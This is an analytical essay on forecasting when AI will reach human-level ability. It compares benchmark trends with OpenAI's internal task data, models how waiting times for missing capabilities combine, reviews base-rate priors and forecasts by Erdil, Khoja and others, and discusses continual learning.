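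These flaws can produce either kind of gap. If the answers to one benchmark leak once, its scores jump and then rise as before. If developers train on more and more tasks resembling the benchmark, the gap between its scores and ability elsewhere can grow every year. Differences in how companies test their models are also a problem. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version of Epoch's index than on the original.

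### What OpenAI sees in its own research

Companies can avoid some of these problems by looking at the work their staff hand to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports success rates for agents working on the company's research. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

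The September edition of *Research acceleration* explains how OpenAI first collected such figures. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. A task could count as a success even if people had stepped in, as they had at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures suggest that it can't do such tasks reliably.

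Results vary widely by type of work. OpenAI, iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give these success rates:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
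| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The table shows how much an average depends on what people ask for. It doesn't isolate which work is hard for agents, because some categories are broader than others and some types of work probably involve longer tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the models' progress if staff began handing over harder work, and overstates it if they learned which jobs agents do well and stuck to those.

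METR's formula can turn these rates into a time horizon, given a typical length for each group. Using the geometric midpoints of 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, the curve through the two March figures crosses 50% at 51 minutes, and the curve through the October figures crosses it at 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or once every five months.

METR's figure of a working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, a gap of 4.2 doublings. If the gap stays constant, it amounts to a lag of 15 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. The gap seems to be widening a little, since that rate would have produced 1.9 doublings between March and October instead of 1.4. If the 2.2 hours doubled every five months, which is OpenAI's own rate, it would reach a working month in May 2029 and a working year in November 2030. Both dates are about two years later than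 those METR's trend gives.

Two pairs of percentages are weak evidence of a trend, and these probably overstate what the agents can do. The September method counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which leaves out much of the work that requires judgement. High-level planning also made up a tiny share of what staff used agents for. OpenAI's data are closer to real work than METR's, but they still under-represent the part that critics worry about most.

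### Naam's case for a widening gap

Naam uses the same OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI.

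Part of this gap comes from whose speed is measured. METR times skilled people who may be new to the software, and an expert who knows it well could be much faster, up to ten times by Naam's account. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect expert speed and METR's don't, a tenfold difference would leave a gap of only 3.3 times at OpenAI, which is 1.7 doublings or six months. Forecasters still have to account for the tenfold difference. If they expect an AI to replace a researcher when it can do a year of that researcher's work, they have to measure tasks by how long the researcher would take.

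Even the full gap moves dates by less than the multiples suggest:

| Comparison | Ratio | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview | 5.2 | 2.4 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 50% against 80% success, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| METR's working week against OpenAI's tasks, 50% success | 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
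| Highest against lowest reading, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 4.6 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Benchmark estimate against OpenAI's tasks, 80% success (Naam) | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Benchmark estimate against Google's tasks, 80% success (Naam) | 41 | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Naam notes that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, but he concedes that under exponential growth even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His case for late dates therefore depends on his other claim, that the gap is growing. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

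The two groups of OpenAI tasks give this some support. The March curve reaches 80% success at about 13 minutes and the October curve at about 16. Those figures imply that the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months, nearly four times as long as the 50% horizon takes. At that rate, it would reach a working year in late 2046, close to the median date that LEAP's superforecasters give for AGI. If this rate is correct and continues, the difference between benchmark tasks and real work could by itself explain forecasts in the 2040s.

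The two rates differ so much because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. In March the success rate fell steeply as tasks got longer, and by October it fell more gently. With the gentler decline, the success rate stays above 50% up to much longer tasks but reaches 80% only on very short ones. Agents may well fail a fixed share of short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a colleague's unwritten preference.

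The 19-month figure is extremely sensitive to small errors because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If the AI classifier had put the October success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks at 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes. Its doubling time would then be seven months, and the projected date for a horizon of one working year would be 2033, 13 years earlier.

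OpenAI sorted tasks into several lengths, so a proper fit would need less guesswork than this one. But Naam's comparison covers only the four months from June to October, in which METR's rate predicts just over one doubling. A change in what researchers asked for could hide that much progress. If 15% of requests were impossible, for example, METR's usual curve would put the model's 80% horizon at a fifth of its true length and its 50% horizon at two-thirds. Impossible requests would slow the horizon's measured growth only if their share rose, which could happen if staff grew more confident in the agents and explained less.

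In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited the rapid growth on METR's chart, Epoch's index and RE-Bench. He adds an argument about what such charts can show, but no new measurements. Some of OpenAI's other evidence fits poorly with Naam's picture. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. Asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would have given up 30%. Evidently, an agent that often fails long tasks when left alone can still be very valuable to someone who supervises it.

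There is good evidence of a large gap between benchmarks and real work, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it widened slightly at 50% success in 2026. The larger widening that Naam finds at 80% could be real, but a few months of data from one company don't establish it. Another year of the same measurements would show whether it is. By late 2027, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks should grow about tenfold, to nearly three hours, if it doubles every 3.6 months, but should still be under half an hour if it doubles every 19 months.

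### Work without a quick answer

METR tried to test judgement more directly in November. Kinniment and colleagues call the capabilities relevant to AI research "harder to measure" in their title. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another test, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short.

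If one model solved 10% of such tasks and its successor solved 20%, forecasters would have the beginnings of a trend. A score of zero can't be expressed as a number of doublings, so it gives them only a starting date. The ability might appear next year, as other abilities have soon after models scored near zero on them, or it might take decades. METR's staff also had to grade the designs themselves, so the score partly reflects their taste, but people have to judge most research proposals the same way.

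The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment in which AI contributed little even though the score was quick and objective, so slow feedback isn't the only difficulty. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed, or some $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

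METR then let six models work from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model achieves more for the money. The results ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR checked them carefully. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The volunteer who maintains the project thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle be added to it, though many weren't very original.

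Those results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, and METR's estimate of human costs is very uncertain. They still complicate the usual distinction between work that can be graded automatically and work that can't. A program can time a training run to the second, but a researcher still has to work out what to try after other people have used up the obvious ideas. Benchmarks with known solutions rarely require models to do this.

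OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit, according to iXBT. They credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training attributed all the main ideas to people, although models helped carry them out. Some who work on pre-training had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure how long that would last. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

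METR's trial of early-2025 tools measured how AI affected ordinary programming, rather than how well it did on separate tasks. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The leading models had time horizons of around an hour on METR's benchmark, so a forecaster would hardly have expected a slowdown. A model that passes many tests can still slow its user down, because the user has to explain the job, read the answer and fix it. METR's later follow-up found signs of a speed-up, which suggests that some benchmark progress has carried over to real work, but METR could not reliably measure how much.

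### Benchmarks plus gaps

Lifland tried to account for the difference between benchmarks and real work in his forecast, using a method he called "benchmarks plus gaps". He extrapolated a demanding benchmark to saturation, the point where AI reaches the top of the benchmark's useful range. He then listed what an AI could still lack, estimated how long each gap would take to close, and added that time to the saturation date.

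In an early version, his target was an AI that makes progress in AI methods five times as fast as it would have been without any AI built after 2024. He argued that AI could achieve this by doing nearly all the engineering in AI research, together with judgement about experiments at the level of a median researcher. He gave roughly even odds that AI would saturate RE-Bench by the end of 2025. After that, he saw four main gaps:

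- handling tasks that take people much longer
- working with poorer feedback
- working in large bodies of code
- becoming much cheaper or faster than people

He also allowed time for gaps he hadn't thought of. He estimated how long all this would take at the pace of 2024, then adjusted for growth in computing power and for AI's help with the research along the way. He found it plausible that AI would reach the target by the end of 2028.

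The method requires a forecaster to state what the benchmark leaves out, so others can argue about each item. It should also improve as harder benchmarks measure the gaps. But Lifland acknowledged that he had limited data for the most important step, estimating how fast AI would cross them. A critic objected that his list lacked the invention of new concepts, since AI might speed up engineering fivefold without helping much with the kind of insight that produced today's language models. Lifland replied that being able to run experiments easily would probably help with new ideas too. He accepted that the method would be of little use to forecasters if a large speed-up itself required a new approach that benchmark trends couldn't predict.

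With the figures from late 2026, the calculation might start in July 2027, when METR's trend reaches a working month. Closing the gap with OpenAI's own tasks adds 15 months. On the gentler curve for those tasks, going from 50% to 80% success takes three more doublings, or 11 months, which brings the date to September 2029. AI would also need to be able to design an experiment or an evaluation that an expert would want to use, and none of the measurements so far shows how many months to add for that.

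## How a list of missing capabilities becomes a date

When no benchmark measures an ability, forecasters have no curve to extend and must judge directly how long it will take to arrive. A complete difficulty-based analysis has five steps:

1. Define human-level ability precisely enough to say what counts as missing.
2. List what present AI systems can't do.
3. Judge which items larger models and more training of the present kind will supply.
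4. Estimate how long researchers will need to find each of the others.
5. Combine those waiting times into one date.

Most cautious analysts work through the first three steps in detail and leave the last two implicit. They explain why AI lacks some ability, argue that scaling won't produce it, and conclude that human-level AI is decades away, without estimating how long the missing discovery would take or whether researchers can look for several at once. Optimists skip the same steps. In press reports, Hassabis lists gaps and gives a date of 2028 or 2029, but no calculation that connects them.

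Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often predict very different dates. Unstated assumptions about the last two steps could explain some of this disagreement, because two forecasters can agree on every item in a list and on how long each will take, and still give dates 29 years apart.

### Five capabilities, three dates

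Suppose AI lacks five capabilities, each with a median waiting time of five years. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, so a capability that is still missing has the same chance of being discovered every year. The probability that a given capability is still missing after t years is then 2^(−t/5), which is a half after five years and a quarter after ten. The average wait is 7.2 years, longer than the median because a few waits are very long.

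If a single advance supplies all five capabilities, the median date is five years away.

If the capabilities are independent and researchers pursue all of them at once, the slowest one sets the date. The median is the time t at which

(1 − 2^(−t/5))⁵ = 0.5

The fifth root of 0.5 is 0.871, so 2^(−t/5) has to equal 0.129, and t = 5 × log₂(1/0.129), or about 15 years.

If work on each capability can't begin until the one before has arrived, the waits add up. The average total is 5 × 7.2 = 36 years. The median is a little shorter, and solves

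e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24) = 0.5, where x = t × ln 2 / 5

The left side is the probability that fewer than five discoveries have happened by time t. It equals a half when x is 4.67, which makes t about 34 years.

| How the five capabilities are related | Median wait | Median date, from November 2026 | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advance supplies all of them | 5 years | 2031 | 50% | 94% |
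| Independent, pursued at the same time | 15 years | 2041 | 3% | 72% |
| Each waits for the one before | 34 years | 2060 | Under 0.1% | 15% |

The number of capabilities on the list matters much less than how they combine, unless they must be solved in sequence. With ten capabilities instead of five, the median rises from 15 to about 20 years if researchers pursue them together, but from 34 to 70 if they must solve them one at a time. If AI can help enough with discoveries to double the speed of research, it would halve every wait, which is a smaller change than moving up one row in the table.

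Forecasters may not know which row applies. A forecaster who assigns 50% probability to a single advance and 50% to a strict sequence gets a median of 17 years, which differs from the median under either assumption alone.

This result also depends heavily on the exponential assumption. If each capability took exactly five years, pursuing all of them at once would also take five years. The other ten years in the second row come from the likelihood that at least one of the five will take much longer. A constant chance of discovery is reasonable for a problem nobody knows how to approach, but it overstates the chance of long delays if researchers are making steady progress and can tell roughly how much remains.

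### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They divide mental ability into ten domains, leave out physical skills, and adapt the tests psychologists give to people. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

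| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

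Nobody seems to have published scores for a 2026 model. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 table. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* assesses GPT-6 Astra, but against the analyst firm's own list of three capabilities.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and the total would reach 100% in early 2029. But long-term memory storage scored zero both times, so extrapolating its score gives no date. Memory retrieval and speed didn't improve either. These three domains hold 23 of the 43 missing points, so extrapolating the total means assuming that more than half of the remaining progress will come from domains that showed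 none. Some of the earlier gains also can't be repeated, because 12 of the 30 points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do in these tests.

A forecaster who thinks a mind is only as good as its weakest part will ignore the total score and predict when AI will gain memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% with no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. If the trend in the total continued, AI would reach 90% around April 2028, and it could do so without any progress on memory. But scoring systems by their weakest domain would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, which hides everything that improved in the 29 months between them.

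The psychological theory behind the list doesn't determine which method is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory specifies the domains but leaves the analyst to decide how to weight and combine them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also have to decide whether a workaround counts. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each task, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think people who mistake them for the real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An employer would care only whether the work gets done, so if the workarounds become good enough, office jobs could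 be automated while a missing ability still keeps AI from meeting their definition of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* leaves the last two steps undone. It says only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. One of its co-authors finished the calculation a few days later. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort the gaps by the size of advance that each needs:

- ordinary research and engineering
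- a "standard breakthrough", such as the first reasoning models in 2024
- a "paradigm shift", such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models

They think ordinary engineering will close every gap except memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with amnesia can't meet his threshold, because scoring above 95% requires more than half the marks for memory storage.

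Khoja's date is early mainly because his list contains only one item that researchers must wait for. If a second breakthrough were needed, with the same waiting time, his median would move from the end of 2028 to mid-2031 if researchers pursued both at once, and to mid-2033 if one had to follow the other. (These figures assume exponential waits. Khoja evidently expects steadier progress, because an exponential wait with his median would not reach 80% until early 2033.)

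The evidence that there is only one such item is uneven. For spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott cite a test on which models' scores rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, compared with a human average of 88.9%. For everyday physics, they cite a test on which the best models did little better than chance, and write only that large improvements from ordinary engineering would not surprise them. They acknowledge that LeCun and others think this gap may need a more fundamental advance. So even this analysis, which extends trends where it has them, relies on judgement for the item that could add years.

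### Dating by base rates

Another approach is to set aside the list and estimate how long efforts of this kind usually take. The simplest version uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before.

Treat each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of producing AGI. Before the first trial, assume that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(N + 2). The chance that the next n trials also fail is

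(N+1)/(N+2) × (N+2)/(N+3) × … × (N+n)/(N+n+1) = (N+1)/(N+n+1)

Historians usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so N is 70 in 2026. The expression equals a half when n is 71, which gives a median date of 2097. The rule also gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. The median wait is always one year longer than the search so far, so each further year without success moves the median date two years later.

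Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this rule and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought that was too high because Laplace's assumption gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, which would have been an unreasonable estimate in 1956 of the chance of building AGI within a year.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial probability, 1/X. In the version he preferred, the chance that the next n trials fail becomes

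(N + X − 1) / (N + X − 1 + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. To choose X, Davidson considered what chance people would give to other ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100. At 1/300, with 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

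He also tried measuring trials in research effort instead of years. If each fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or in the computing power used for training counts as a trial, a decade of rapid growth contains many more trials than a typical past decade.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with serious research starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
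| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson then weighted these versions and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100, so this approach gives no median date this century.

His calculations also show that past failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Anyone whose base-rate estimate for AGI by 2036 is below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

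Davidson tested models in which AGI requires meeting several separate goals, either in parallel or in sequence. These models give a lower chance of success in the first decades of research but barely change the probability of AGI by 2036, because Davidson made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already met by 2020. The five-capability calculation gives much later dates when the capabilities must be achieved in sequence, because it assumes that all five are still missing.

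Base rates ignore visible progress. Davidson asks what people would believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures for researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI didn't exist yet. They would not know whether the best AI could play draughts or write software. Davidson deliberately left this evidence out and meant his figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. But there is now so much evidence about what AI can do that the starting point should have little influence on a forecast made in 2026.

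A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, calls the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson answers that his model doesn't need AI research to consist of real trials. It uses trials to generate a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires, and forecasters can judge whether that distribution is reasonable without believing the trials are real. But they still have to choose the first-trial probability, which affects his results more than any other input.

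### Erdil's case for 2045

Forecasters can also count past advances to estimate how long each capability on a list will take to arrive. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave a date of around 2045 for an AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does. Erdil is a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who expected such an AI about five years sooner, explained the reasoning.

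Over the previous decade, Besiroglu said, developers had increased the computing power used for training by a factor of one billion to ten billion. During that time AI acquired about three major capabilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly in areas such as mathematics and programming. That is about one capability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computing power. AI might still need coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full grasp of images and sound. But computing power could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

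The two ways of counting give very different dates. Suppose that computing power keeps growing tenfold a year until budgets hit this limit, and that afterwards it doubles every two and a half years as hardware gets cheaper, the rate Cotra assumed. Each further factor of ten then takes more than eight years. Starting from April 2025:

| Capabilities still missing | One every three years | One per thousandfold increase in computing power |
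|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2045–2053 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2070–2078 |

Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu published such a table. It leaves out better training methods, which would bring the right-hand dates forward if they kept improving after budgets stopped growing. The table shows why Erdil and Besiroglu consider computing power so important. With three capabilities missing, the date differs by about 40 years depending on whether we count years or computing power.

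Patel challenged the link between capabilities and computing power. He argued that turning a language model into a usable chatbot took perhaps 1% more computing power, that reasoning had also turned out to need little, and that independent action might be just as easy to add. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy to add only because developers had already built the large models, data and chips it depends on, and that in 2015 the problem would have seemed insurmountable. They therefore disagree about whether the remaining capabilities are like reasoning in 2024, when almost everything needed was in place, or like reasoning in 2015.

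*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar argument between Erdil and another forecaster, Matthew Barnett. Barnett pointed out that AI had advanced quickly in games, language and mathematics once researchers found the right approach to each, and thought independent action could be next. Erdil answered that those breakthroughs had depended on a billionfold increase in computing power within a decade, which developers may not be able to repeat.

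In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Because no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, he extrapolates revenue rather than counting missing capabilities. He estimates that the world's wages for remote work total roughly $20 trillion a year. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

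Erdil expects the growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He projects that the growth rate will fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings would take about 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

He reaches a similar date by comparing computers with brains. AI models still learn less efficiently than people, so he expects them to need at least as much computing power as the human workers they replace. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy about ten times his estimate of the computing power of all human brains combined. He also gives only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, AI progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more hardware.

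Erdil's date therefore depends more on the supply of chips than on undiscovered ideas. Even if developers worked out every item on Besiroglu's list next year, Erdil would still expect them to need far more chips to automate all remote work. A forecaster who thinks chips and money are plentiful can accept the same list and give a much earlier date.

Erdil doesn't seem to have published a revised forecast. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks how forecasters have changed their minds, includes him in its chart but gives no new date for him. Everyone in that chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Erdil's forecast of 2045 as its example of a late one.

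### How quickly earlier items fell

Critics of difficulty-based analysis complain that a list of missing capabilities leaves out those AI has already acquired. Because analysts also add newly noticed weaknesses, the list can look just as daunting every year. A forecaster who reads only the latest version can't tell how long items usually stay on it.

The table from Hendrycks and colleagues allows a rough estimate. GPT-4 scored below half marks in eight of the ten domains and GPT-5 in five, so three domains reached half marks in 29 months, or about one every ten months. If the other five follow one at a time at the same pace, the last will reach half marks in about mid-2029. If researchers are working on all five at once, the same record implies a median wait of 3.6 years for each, and the last will reach half marks in early 2036.

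A strict sequence now gives the earlier date, but it gave the latest one when each capability took five years. That earlier calculation assumed one discovery every seven years on average, about nine times slower than this record. Analysts who expect a long sequence of slow discoveries therefore need to explain why the pace would drop so much. They may be able to, since the easiest domains were presumably solved first, part of the gain came from adding image and sound processing, and half marks are well short of human level. The estimate could also be far off because the table has only two models.

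Scores on harder tests can rise quickly too. Forrester reports that leading models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and that about six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI that improved its memory. Still, the model loses what it learned once the run ends, so this result doesn't remove long-term memory from the list.

Critics also complain that analysts rarely specify what result would prove their lists wrong. If an analyst says that AI lacks "real understanding" but names no test, no amount of progress can count against the claim. Some analysts are more specific. Khoja's forecast has a threshold and two deadlines, though nobody can check it until someone scores the new models. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released commercial game, with no tutorials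 online, and play it to the end, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion. ARC-AGI-3 also uses unfamiliar games, but they are much simpler than most commercial ones.

Defenders of the lists reply that a trend can't reveal a missing ability that no benchmark measures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on benchmarks to looking for a lost object under a streetlight because the light is better there. It argues that even OpenAI's GDPval, an expensive set of realistic tasks from many occupations, has this problem. The total score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while the score for memory storage stayed at zero, so anyone who followed only the total would have missed that gap.

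METR's trend could hide the same gap. Workarounds for missing memory should fail mainly on tasks that take days or weeks, and METR's suite included few of those before the autumn. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that long inputs can't replace memory, models should start to fail those tasks disproportionately often, and the time horizon should grow more slowly until someone solves the memory problem.

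## The capabilities said to be missing, and the evidence on each

Most AI researchers have doubted that larger versions of present systems would reach human level. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Researchers may not have changed their minds, because the two polls had different questions and respondents. Someone who expected current methods to need a modest addition could doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI without thinking that it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

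Neither figure shows which capability the respondents thought was missing. The best-known critics of scaling name specific ones. Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy point to learning on the job, François Chollet to learning unfamiliar tasks quickly, Yann LeCun to understanding the physical world, and Gary Marcus to reasoning reliably about things unlike the training data. Most of those who give dates expect AGI, or the capability they consider missing, by the mid-2030s. This is the early end of the range that Sarma and colleagues give for people who think the present architecture lacks something.

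### Learning on the job

Developers train a language model and then freeze its weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Customers' conversations with the model don't change its weights, so it can use new information only while that information is in its context, the text it is currently processing. The context has a maximum length, and a new session starts with an empty one.

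Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He compared a language model's weights to a hazy recollection of the internet and its context to working memory. He thought models had no equivalent of the way people turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge, perhaps during sleep.

A language model can store far more detail about text in its context than about text it was trained on. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits per weight, the weights can hold at most 0.075 bits for each token of training text. When the same model processes a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. At that rate, a million tokens would fill more than 300 gigabytes of chip memory. Newer designs compress this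 data, but in most of them it still grows with every token.

Patel (2025) spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten, but was more bothered that the models never improved. His human editors noticed what worked with the audience and got better over months, while a model lost his corrections at the end of each session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

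Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning, learning that continues while the model is in use, might take another five to ten years. He expected companies to release weak versions much sooner. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after 2030, because developers could not keep quadrupling training compute every year.

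He finds further support in how companies spend their money. In an essay quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that they pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves. But even if models could do so in two or three years, a company might pay for the training to have something to sell until then.

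A co-author of *AI 2027* replied to Patel that they agreed about almost everything except continual learning, which he expected by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive early. That would require fitting four or five years of research at the 2025 pace into 2028. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in late 2026 was a factor of about two, much of it on work with measurable results.

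Greenblatt disputes that AI lacks a whole kind of learning that people have. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but it is improving at both. He suspects that ordinary retraining on Patel's corrections would already fix AI's failures on the podcast tasks, and that companies haven't made this easy because other weaknesses usually matter more. He also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. An AI that learned that efficiently would be far above human level, because developers would soon be using 10²⁷ operations in a single training run, over 3,000 times the perhaps 3 × 10²³ in a human lifetime.

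Researchers have started to store new experience in a model's weights. The main obstacle is that storing something new tends to damage what the weights already hold. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and then train on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without the text, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. Earlier knowledge still faded as the updates accumulated. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reduced that damage in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed one copy of a model a worked example and used its answers to teach a copy that hadn't seen the example. This let a single model learn several skills in turn, though nobody has shown a model doing this over six months of someone's job.

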